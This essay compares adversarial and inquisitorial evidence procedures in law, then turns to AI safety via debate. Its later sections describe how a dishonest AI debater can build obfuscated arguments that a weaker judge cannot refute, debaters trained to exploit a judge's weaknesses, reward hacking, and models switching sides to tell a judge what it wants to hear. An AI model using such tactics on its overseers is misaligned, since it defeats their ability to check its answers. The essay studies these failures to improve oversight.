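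Finally, the judge has to be able to weigh the evidence once both sides have shown it. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the judge can be naive about the parties' motives but must understand what the complete evidence implies. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision Making*, find that when parties offer competing interpretations of the evidence, the court's decisions are biased towards the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias disappears as the amount of evidence grows, or as the court gets better at telling which interpretation fits, but a jury listening to two statisticians argue about seven small studies has neither much evidence nor the skill to tell which interpretation fits.

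### Paying for two searches

Somebody also has to find the facts. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares paying one neutral person to investigate both sides of a question with paying two people to investigate one side each. The argument depends on what the investigators' pay can be tied to.

Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers. Searching for evidence that favors one side, the plaintiff or the defendant, costs $1,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. If only one side's evidence turns up, the court decides for that side. If both or neither turn up, it leaves things as they are. Whoever pays for the searches can see the court's decision but not how hard anyone looked.

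Two advocates each earn a fee only if their own side wins. When both search, each wins 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time, so a fee of about $4,760 is just enough, on average, to cover the $1,000 each spends on searching. Together the two advocates cost $2,000 on average, the same as their searches.

A neutral investigator earns a fee if the court decides for either side. Searching one side earns the fee 30% of the time, and searching both earns it 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. The second search adds only 12 percentage points because it sometimes finds evidence that cancels out the first. To justify the $1,000 cost of the second search, the fee has to be at least $1,000/0.12, or about $8,330, which raises the average cost to $3,500. If each search succeeded half the time or more, the second search wouldn't make the fee any more likely, so no fee of this kind would make it worthwhile. Paying the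 investigator when nothing changes doesn't help either, because the surest way to earn that payment is not to search.

These figures make the neutral investigator look better than they should, because the investigator might stop after one successful search, or find evidence for both sides and hide half of it. An advocate doesn't have this conflict, because their job is to find evidence for one side while someone else looks for evidence for the other.

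The model's weak point is its assumption that pay depends on the decision. Continental judges draw a salary whoever wins, and may care about doing the job well. One could also pay investigators for the information itself. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the model to such contracts and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

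Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested whether partisans search harder for evidence. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in the case of a man who had stabbed a friend during a fight and claimed self-defence. The students bought facts from the experimenter, at a price that rose with each purchase, and then chose which to pass on to the judge. Half were to help one party, and part of their pay depended on that party winning. The rest were to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters also varied the share of available facts that favoured a student's side (25%, 50% or 75%).

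Partisan students bought significantly more facts than neutral students only when the evidence was going against them, about 26 on average compared with about 20. This gives Dewatripont and Tirole only weak support, because the neutral students had a financial reason to economize and usually searched as hard as the partisans. Two partisan lawyers didn't give the judge more distinct facts than two neutral ones.

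The mix of facts that reached the judge did change. In the rows with one partisan, the percentages refer to facts that favour the partisan's client.

| Lawyers | Favourable share of facts found | Favourable share shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 50% | about 50% |
| Two neutral | 25% | about 25% |
| Two partisans | 50% | about 50% |
| Two partisans | 25% | 36% |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50% | 60% |
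| One partisan, one neutral | 25% | 33% |
| One partisan, one neutral | 75% | 88% |

A lone partisan always tilted the evidence towards the client. With two partisans, the tilt disappeared when the case was balanced, but otherwise it favoured the partisan with the weaker case, who had searched harder. Lind and colleagues point out that this could be useful if the evidence found so far is unrepresentative. If it is representative, the stronger case looks weaker to the judge than it is. In these results, the neutral pairs reported what they had found most accurately, but they were students who had been told to be fair and had no reason not to be.

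### Who chooses the tests

Even an arguer who has to report every result can gain a lot by choosing which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted, guilty or not. Everybody knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge reasons perfectly and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs the investigation but must by law report the outcome fully and honestly.

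With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt for 3/7 of innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants:

1. All 30 guilty defendants get a "guilty" result.
2. Of the 70 innocent defendants, 30 get a "guilty" result and 40 get an "innocent" one.
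3. A "guilty" result therefore means a 30/60 = 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict.

The judge convicts 60% of defendants, while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence. The judge's belief in guilt rises to 50% in 60% of cases and falls to zero in the other 40%, so it still averages 30%. But the theorem applies to beliefs, and the prosecutor cares about decisions. When the judge's belief falls from 30% to zero, the prosecutor loses nothing, because the judge would have acquitted anyway. The investigation is also useless to the judge, who makes 30 mistakes per 100 defendants either way. Without it, the judge would acquit everyone, including 30 guilty people, and with it the judge convicts 30 innocent people.

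A stricter standard of proof makes this much harder. In general, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can get is the share of guilty defendants divided by the probability of guilt the judge requires. If the judge requires 90%, the rate is 0.3/0.9, or about 33%, and the judge convicts only about three innocent people per 100 defendants. Robertson finds that persuasion also becomes less effective when the judge is loss-averse, meaning that the judge weighs losses more heavily than equal gains. Civil courts, with their "more likely than not" standard, are closer to the original example.

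Prosecutors can't set error rates this precisely, but they and the police do decide whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and how to run a line-up. If the suspect is the only tall man in the line-up, a witness who saw a tall man will pick him out if he is guilty, and often even if he is innocent. In *Wade*, the Supreme Court ruled, over White's dissent, that a defendant has the right to a lawyer at a line-up held after indictment. This lets the defence see how the police set up the line-up.

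Outsiders can't easily detect the problem from conviction rates. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) describes a newcomer who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors designed their investigations as above, half of those convicted were guilty and none of those acquitted were, so 20% of defendants are guilty. At the other extreme, everyone convicted was guilty and so were almost half of those acquitted, which means nearly 70% of defendants are guilty.

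An opponent who can order tests changes the outcome. Of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result, 30 are guilty. Suppose the defence orders a test that conclusively identifies one of the guilty defendants. That leaves 29 guilty and 30 innocent, a 49% chance of guilt, and the judge acquits all 59. The prosecution would then want another test. As long as the judge is unsure and both sides can order any test, the losing side can gain from another one. The testing therefore stops only when the judge knows the truth. In practice, tests are limited and cost money, and the judge usually has to decide well before then.

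Cross-examination is a limited version of this contest. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) model a party that may have shown the court one piece of evidence while hiding another. The opponent chooses questions to suggest that something is missing, and honest witnesses sometimes fail cross-examination, as White's description of defence lawyers would suggest. For a given body of evidence, cross-examination shifts some errors from one side to the other without changing the overall chance of a wrong decision. But it also makes gathering evidence less worthwhile for both parties, so decisions get worse overall.

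The result is better if the witness's own lawyer can then ask further questions (*redirect examination*). This restores the credibility of some honest witnesses and some dishonest ones, but Fluet and Lanzi show that the first effect is larger. With the same evidence, the court then makes fewer mistakes than it would without cross-examination. Parties still have less reason to gather evidence, so the net effect could be good or bad.

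### A judge who settles on an answer

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that people who investigate a case alone tend to settle on a theory too early, and that two advocates keep the question open longer. In a 1972 experiment, Thibaut, Walker and Lind found that deciders' prior biases affected their decisions less when two people presented the facts than when one person did. A single presenter only loosely resembles an inquisitorial court, however.

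But hearing both sides doesn't stop people from fitting the evidence to a conclusion. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999), Holyoak and Simon gave students an invented libel case. An investor, Jack Smith, had posted a gloomy message about a software company, Quest, on an internet message board. Quest's share price collapsed, and the company went bankrupt and sued him. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message had caused the collapse, whether Smith had acted out of spite, and whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which can be sued for libel, or a telephone system, which can't.

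Before they heard about the case, the students rated similar claims separately, in unrelated settings. Afterwards they gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. Researchers combined the ratings into a score from −5, for complete agreement with Smith's side, to +5, for complete agreement with Quest's. The main analysis covers 48 students. Those who found for Quest moved from an average of 0.37 before the case to 1.42 after the verdict, and those who found for Smith moved from −0.20 to −1.56. The students split 26 to 22 on the verdict, yet three quarters of them rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

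Half of the students in the main analysis also rated the arguments at an intermediate stage, when they had given only a preliminary leaning and thought they were waiting to hear another judge's ruling. Their ratings had already shifted by then and changed little afterwards, so the students weren't simply defending a verdict they had already announced. (These results exclude six students who changed sides between the two stages.) Holyoak and Simon conclude that people reach a decision partly by bringing the separate arguments into line with it, so the reasons and the verdict influence each other.

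Some of this movement could be reasonable, since somebody who decides that Smith was spiteful has grounds for doubting that his message was true. It is harder to explain why opinions about Smith's case should affect judgments of whether the internet resembles a newspaper. Students at first rated the two comparisons more or less independently, but by the end, those who liked one tended to dislike the other, with a correlation of −0.65.

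In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon changed only Smith's history. When Smith had a record of unscrupulous behaviour towards companies, 78% of students found for Quest, compared with 28% when he had a record of honest concern. The bad record also made students more likely to think that the message was unfounded and that it had caused the collapse. Their views about free speech and the newspaper comparison shifted in the same direction, but the shifts were not statistically significant.

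If a judge writes that all six disputed points favour one side, an overseer might treat them as six independent reasons. If each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would raise a 50% probability to 92%. If one point persuaded the judge and the rest followed, the figure should be closer to 60%. A judge with good reason to distrust an expert could easily become too hard on the expert's other choices. Rosenstengel's mistaken objection to the weights in Wells's meta-analysis might be an example, though we can't tell from her opinion.

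### Making the other side show its evidence

In many lawsuits, one party holds most of the facts. For example, a farmer with Parkinson's disease suing a chemical company doesn't know what the company's toxicologists found. American civil courts address this through *discovery*, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath before trial. Parker (2009), in *Comparative Civil Procedure and Transnational "Harmonization"*, describes expansive discovery as a distinctive feature of American procedure that proposals for uniform international rules would eliminate.

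Discovery brings a real trial closer to the conditions that Milgrom and Roberts assumed, but it has gaps. Experts who testify in federal court normally have to disclose the facts they considered, their fee and the other cases in which they recently testified. But a party usually doesn't have to disclose the experts it consulted and decided not to call. If five experts each have a 20% chance of reaching the answer a party wants, and their opinions are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will, and the court may never hear about the ones who didn't.

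*Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court case, gives criminal defendants a separate protection. John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery in which a man was killed, but said his companion, Donald Boblit, had done the killing. Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but held back one in which Boblit admitted to the killing, and a jury sentenced Brady to death. The Court ruled that prosecutors violate the Constitution if they withhold favourable evidence that the defence has requested and that is material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith. Later rulings dropped the need for a request and extended the rule to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness and to evidence known only to the police.

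The weakness is in the word "material", which under the later rulings means there is a reasonable probability that disclosing the evidence would have changed the result. Prosecutors apply this test to their own cases before trial. A prosecutor who is already sure of a defendant's guilt may sincerely think that a conflicting witness statement wouldn't make a difference, much as Holyoak and Simon's students came to find the losing arguments weak. Gross and colleagues (2020), in a report for the National Registry of Exonerations, found that officials had concealed favourable evidence in 44% of 2,400 cases in which a convicted person was later cleared. Those cases aren't a random sample of convictions, so we can't infer from the figure how often officials conceal evidence in general.

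*Brady* also covers only the evidence the state has, not the tests it chose not to run. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate clothing that might have cleared Larry Youngblood of a sexual assault. The Supreme Court let the conviction stand because the police hadn't acted in bad faith, and it said they had no constitutional duty to perform any particular tests. In 2000 a DNA test on other evidence from the case showed that Youngblood was innocent. So the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example could comply fully with *Brady* and still convict 30 innocent people. The defence needs money to run its own tests.

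### Unequal resources

A common objection to adversarial justice is that the richer side can search harder for evidence. In Demougin and Deffains's model (*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, 2008), the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost than the inquisitorial one. But the parties' wealth limits what they can spend on investigation, which can produce large inequalities, so an inquisitorial system in which the state controls the spending may still be better.

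*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court, which relies on the most favourable evidence each party produces, and an inquisitorial court, which averages a neutral sample. In this model, neither is always better. Suppose honest estimates of a plaintiff's losses are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and the right award is $50,000. Each side collects several estimates and shows the court only the one that favours it most, and the court awards the amount halfway between the two.

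| Estimates the plaintiff collects | Estimates the defendant collects | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | $50,000 |
| 19 | 4 | $57,500 |
| 99 | 4 | $59,500 |
| 99 | 1 | $74,500 |

The two sides' biases cancel out on average if they search equally hard; otherwise, the richer side gains. But going from 19 estimates to 99 gains the plaintiff only $2,000, because the best of 19 is already close to the top of the range. Going from one estimate to four saves the defendant $15,000. The exact amounts depend on the estimates being evenly spread, but each extra estimate normally helps less than the one before.

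This suggests a partial reply to the objection, which is that a court doesn't have to make the two sides equal, so long as the poorer one can afford a decent search. Since *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), American states have had to provide lawyers for defendants who face serious criminal charges and can't afford one, though a lawyer with hundreds of clients and no money for experts may be closer to having one estimate than four. In civil cases, law firms often work for a share of the winnings and can spread the cost of an expert over thousands of clients. This let the paraquat plaintiffs take on two large companies, but four of their cases failed when the court excluded the testimony of the one expert they all relied on.

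Helping the poorer side adds to the total cost of litigation. Parisi's *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* treats a lawsuit as a contest in which each party decides how much effort to put into winning, and much of one side's spending may only offset the other's. In the example above, if both sides went from 9 estimates to 19, the average award would still be $50,000. Individual awards would vary less, but the parties would be paying for 20 more estimates.

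## Debates between AI systems with assigned sides

Companies train AI systems partly by having people rate their answers. This works only as long as people can tell a good answer from one that just looks good. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping the raters by having another AI system attack the answer, as an opposing lawyer would in court. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers often compare this with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for an assigned answer and the judge hears no opponent.

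### How a debate narrows

A debate goes roughly like this:

1. Two systems, Alice and Bob, see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, each attacking the weakest point in the opponent's case or replying to an attack.
3. They continue until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to settle.
4. The judge picks a winner. One system's gain is the other's loss.

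Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to consider only passports and can ignore beaches, prices and other factors. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because a debater who abandons an answer loses.

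Debate can greatly reduce the judge's work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. Alice must also say how many there are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 rounds only one number is left, so the judge has to do only 20 additions and check whether that number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

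In an idealized debate between perfect players, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in a long game of Go. If only one player argued, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers have proofs that are quick to check.

Debate as a training method depends on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best way to win is to tell the truth, and training systems to win debates should make them honest. Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test, and they didn't want to force any system to lie, so their debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, because two debaters who both chose to tell the truth wouldn't show whether a judge can catch a lie. Like the hired arguer's conclusion, a randomly assigned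 answer is no evidence by itself, so the judge can learn only from the rest of what the debater says.

A small experiment in the 2018 paper suggests that fixing the conclusion can help the judge. The judge was a program that recognized handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two other programs, which could see the whole image, then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other trying to mislead the judge. When the lying program had to name its digit at the start, the honest program won 88.9% of the time, even though it had to beat all nine possible lies. When the lying program could leave its answer open and respond to the mistake the judge seemed likely to make, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time. The lying program was easier to beat when it had to defend one answer, just as Wells would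 have been easier to question if he had committed to one definition of "occupational".

### A flaw that nobody can find

Bob could catch Alice's mistake about the primes because Bob could count primes too. In other debates, Bob may know that Alice's argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime. If it were, then 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,051. It doesn't, so both debaters know that the number isn't prime, although neither has found a factor. Alice has to argue that it is prime, and makes three claims:

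- No number from 2 to 30 divides it.
- No number from 31 to 60 divides it.
- No number from 61 to 89 divides it.

Together these claims would prove Alice's answer, because any factor above 89 would have to be paired with one below 89. Bob can find the false claim with a calculator, since 8,051 = 83 × 97. But if the number had 600 digits, Bob might have no practical way to find a factor and could only say that one of Alice's claims must be false. Almost any range the judge checked would contain no factors.

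Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, don't think the example with primes would cause much trouble in practice, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and discount the argument. They were more worried by what happened when people debated physics problems. For every problem they were studying, they found that a dishonest debater could build a false argument that they couldn't tell apart from an honest one. The recipe is roughly this:

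1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. It should be the kind of claim an honest debater would make, and it should support your answer if the judge accepts it.
3. Argue for that claim in the same way, and keep going.

A debater can search backward from its assigned conclusion with almost no regard for whether the premises are true. This is hard to catch because the debater doesn't know which claims are false either, so there is no particular lie to expose.

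Checking one random step of a long argument tells a judge little about whether the whole argument is sound. If an argument has 100 steps that all have to be right, and one is flawed, a random step will still pass inspection 99% of the time. A step from an honest argument will always pass. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so a judge who starts at 50% moves to about 50.3%. Dishonest debaters can also exploit this difficulty by claiming that a sound argument must have a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano began to write out one honest argument, and less than half of it took up about 30 steps. A judge who was 99% sure of each of 60 such steps should be only 55% sure that they were all right, if the chances of error were independent.

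Barnes and Christiano point out that honest experts often can't give their real reasons, so asking whether a debater has given its own is not a reliable way to spot obfuscated arguments. A physicist may see the answer at once from long experience, then have to construct a quite different argument for somebody without that experience. Oppy's complaint about Aquinas would apply to both the honest physicist and a dishonest debater.

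### Putting a probability on every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest system can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument, which loses the main advantage of narrowing the argument down.

A later proposal keeps the narrowing but changes Bob's job. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

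1. Alice, the *prover*, gives an answer, and Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice breaks the argument into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for these claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something a human can judge. Alice scores points in proportion to Bob's error, but loses points if the error is in the other direction.

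Suppose Alice makes 100 claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each claim a 99% chance of being true but says they can't all be true. If Alice picks a claim and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points 99% of the time and loses 0.99 points 1% of the time. Her average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer gives her an advantage.

The danger is that Bob can now use vague doubt against a good argument. If all 100 claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can give each claim a 99% chance of being true and still reject the conclusion. Alice can prove Bob wrong about any particular claim, but she earns only 0.01 points for it.

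Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by assuming that Alice can find a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each of its claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all of its 100 claims has ρ = 100. Their example of a more stable argument is that most studies of a drug found that it works. Suppose 200 of 300 studies did. About 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so to reject the conclusion outright, Bob has to give each a 25% chance of being wrong. This gives ρ = 4. Alice then gains 0.25 points by showing that one study is sound, which is a much bigger penalty for Bob's unreasonable doubt.

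The assumption limits what the protocol can accept, but it doesn't weaken the protection against false arguments. With enough computation, an honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice on average when the argument is unstable. However, the judge will also reject true answers for which Alice can find only unstable arguments. A long mathematical proof, for example, is unstable because a single bad step can ruin it. Lean's kernel handles such proofs well because it checks every step. The prover-estimator protocol is better suited to conclusions with many separate pieces of support, as in much of science and law.

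The work that the theorem allows Bob grows exponentially with the number of claims in each step. Going from five claims to ten multiplies it by about 65,000, so Alice has to split each claim into just a few parts. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues fixed by changing the definition of stability. The theorem is about idealized players and doesn't show how well real AI systems or human judges would do.

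### One advocate or two

The first good evidence that debate helps people came from a study with human debaters, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Its participants were 19 people at New York University, most of them from the university's debating team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued about a hard question on it, one assigned the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. In the consultancy version, a single expert argued for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half.

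Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. If they erred equally often in both directions, a judge's verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 5 (0.84/0.16) after a debate and about 3 after hearing one consultant. False answers are harder to support with real quotations, so even an arguer whose side was decided by chance can leave a listener better informed, as dkl9 would expect.

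The honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, while the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts. Better arguers should overlook less but also be better at hiding evidence, so Michael and colleagues expected greater skill to improve debate and harm consultancy. They added the consultancy condition partway through the study, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. With GPT-4 as the arguer, they found no difference between debate and consultancy, perhaps because it wasn't yet good enough at either.

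Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this idea with language models. According to Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which argue without an opponent, and so became less accurate. But in debates, stronger and more persuasive models made judges more accurate. Whether persuasiveness helps or harms an overseer therefore depends on whether an equally persuasive opponent argues the other side.

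Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Consultancy again did worse than debate, but the gap was smaller. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the benefit in the story experiments may have come from debaters finding useful quotations for a judge who couldn't look for them.

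Assigned consultancy is also an easy baseline for debate to beat. If a coin toss decides which side the consultant argues, a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right 50% of the time, however much the consultant knows. If the consultant chooses its own answer, the same judge will be right as often as the consultant is.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoid this problem by not assigning sides. One model, the proposer, solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution. In a debate, a critic then says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model judges whether the solution is right, and this judgment is the label needed to reward the proposer during training. Correctness was easy to measure because the problems had test cases or known answers.

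Elasky and colleagues tried five pairs of stronger and weaker models, and scored the judges by how well they recognized right and wrong solutions, giving equal weight to each. Adding a critic raised the score by about 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges became 7 to 10 points less likely to approve a wrong solution. Approving a wrong solution is probably the more important error to avoid in training, because it rewards the model for bad reasoning. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't have the same effect on the programming problems.

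In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also did less of its own checking. A small OpenAI model acting as judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It treated the critic's argument as testimony and summarized what each side said instead of testing it. With only five pairs, we can't tell how far this explanation generalizes.

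The rebuttals added nothing, which is more awkward for the original proposal. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as those who saw the whole exchange. The narrowing that makes debate so powerful in theory had no detectable effect here, though it may still matter for longer arguments or when models train on debates over a long period.

There is less evidence on training models through debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent results in its literature review. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weaker model as judge and improved their accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training with debate reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a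 high score without doing what its trainers wanted.

### Judges who have already made up their minds

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that if one debater opened with a falsehood the judge already believed, the other might not be able to change the judge's mind. Two recent studies looked at judges who start with an opinion.

Recchia and colleagues gave each of 192 people four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question, discussed it with an older GPT model, and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answers were right on exactly three of the four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

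People did better after talking to the model, but their final accuracy of 71% was below the 75% they would have achieved by copying its initial answers. Reading arguments for both sides didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, though it helped when the model was wrong, because participants were less inclined to follow it. On average, participants multiplied the odds on the model's answer by about 5 if they hadn't read the arguments and by about 3 if they had. A source that is right 75% of the time justifies a factor of 3, so reading the arguments appears to have corrected excessive trust in the model. But participants who read them gave somewhat less accurate final probabilities by a standard scoring rule, so the arguments may have confused some people as well as making them more sceptical.

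Carro and colleagues ran a much larger study in 2026, with 507 people in five experiments and more than 40 others with AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Each person answered the same question before and after reading one debate or one consultancy.

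| Judge and arrangement | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people with weighted votes, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the procedure had no effect. The improvement among people is encouraging but smaller than it looks, because the debate group happened to start below 50%, and people who forgot their first answer and guessed again would also have improved on average. The percentages suggest that the group had about 92 people. If so, 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance, with a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68%.

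Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have got worse, though a fall of that size could be chance. The improvement could also be chance, since about two in 40 experiments would reach p < .05 even if debate had no effect. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly before the debate, which left few wrong answers for debate to correct and many right ones it could change.

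Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit for people carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on these rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the experiment gives no real support for this claim.

Having several AI judges discuss the case didn't reliably help either. In groups of similar judges, correct minorities gave in more often than incorrect ones, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups. These results count against the hope that lies are harder to defend, at least when those doing the persuading are all alike.

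### Better arguments for the side they reject

In most debate experiments, lying means arguing for the wrong answer. But a debater may believe a wrong answer, and may have to argue against a right answer that it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what a model believes from the side it has to defend.

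The researchers started with 300 questions of opinion, most of them moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put each question to four models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, several times and in different words. They dropped any question on which a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145, and treated the stable answers as the models' beliefs. They admit this is a fairly weak test of belief, but it does show which side a model takes when nobody has told it to win.

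The models then debated each other in every pairing. In the main format, the debaters wrote each round at the same time, each model argued for both sides of every question, and the judge saw the arguments in both orders. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. (When debaters took turns instead, the judge favoured whoever spoke second.)

All four models won more often when arguing for what they believed, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

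They then had another model, GPT-5, compare pairs of arguments without telling it what the author believed. Both arguments in a pair were by the same model on the same question, one for the side it believed and one for the other side. GPT-5 tended to choose the argument against the author's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. All three differences were highly statistically significant.

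To explain why the better arguments lose, Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and leads people to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which may seem better, though they aren't sure this applies to AI systems. A simpler possibility is that some sides need more defending. Several of the dilemmas are very one-sided, such as whether a judge should take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go. "No" hardly needs an argument, while anybody defending "yes" has to come up with examples and evidence, so the worse conclusion could end up with the more impressive argument.

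The judge's beliefs could also explain why the models won more often when they believed what they were saying. The judge is also a language model, and it probably shares most of the debaters' views on bribery. When different models repeatedly debated the same question, it picked the same side about 85% of the time. Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial part. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs from the start, the side they believed would usually win even if belief did nothing to improve their arguments. Making every model argue both sides prevents an unfair match between two models, but it doesn't remove this problem. A better test would use questions on which the debater and the judge are known to disagree.

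So the finding about persuasiveness is weaker evidence for debate than it first appears. This objection applies less to the finding about quality, since GPT-5 preferred the arguments for the side the models had rejected. But that finding comes from a single AI rater and from questions with no agreed answers, so we can't calculate how often the better argument supported the correct side.

Suppose the same thing happened on factual questions. If a model's beliefs are right 80% of the time, and a rater prefers its argument for the side it doesn't believe 60% of the time, whether or not the belief is true, then the preferred argument supports the right answer in 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of cases. An overseer who had the model argue both sides and went with the better argument would do worse than a coin toss, while one who asked the model for its opinion would be right 80% of the time. These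 numbers are invented, and a small change to them would make the better argument right slightly more than half the time. But clear writing and plentiful evidence seem to reflect the model's skill, and how much work the conclusion needed, more than whether the conclusion is true.

Letting the model choose its side doesn't necessarily solve this. In another part of their experiment, Carro and colleagues described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with its beliefs, then asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution was told that the judge was vindictive and liked vigilante justice. All four models switched sides far more often than when they knew nothing about the judge. Their choice was therefore evidence of what the judge wanted to hear, much as the hired arguer's conclusion was evidence of who had bid more. The models had been told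 to win, so this doesn't show what they would do if asked for the truth. But training by debate also rewards winning, so letting models choose their answers, as the original proposal does, may be less of a safeguard than it seems.

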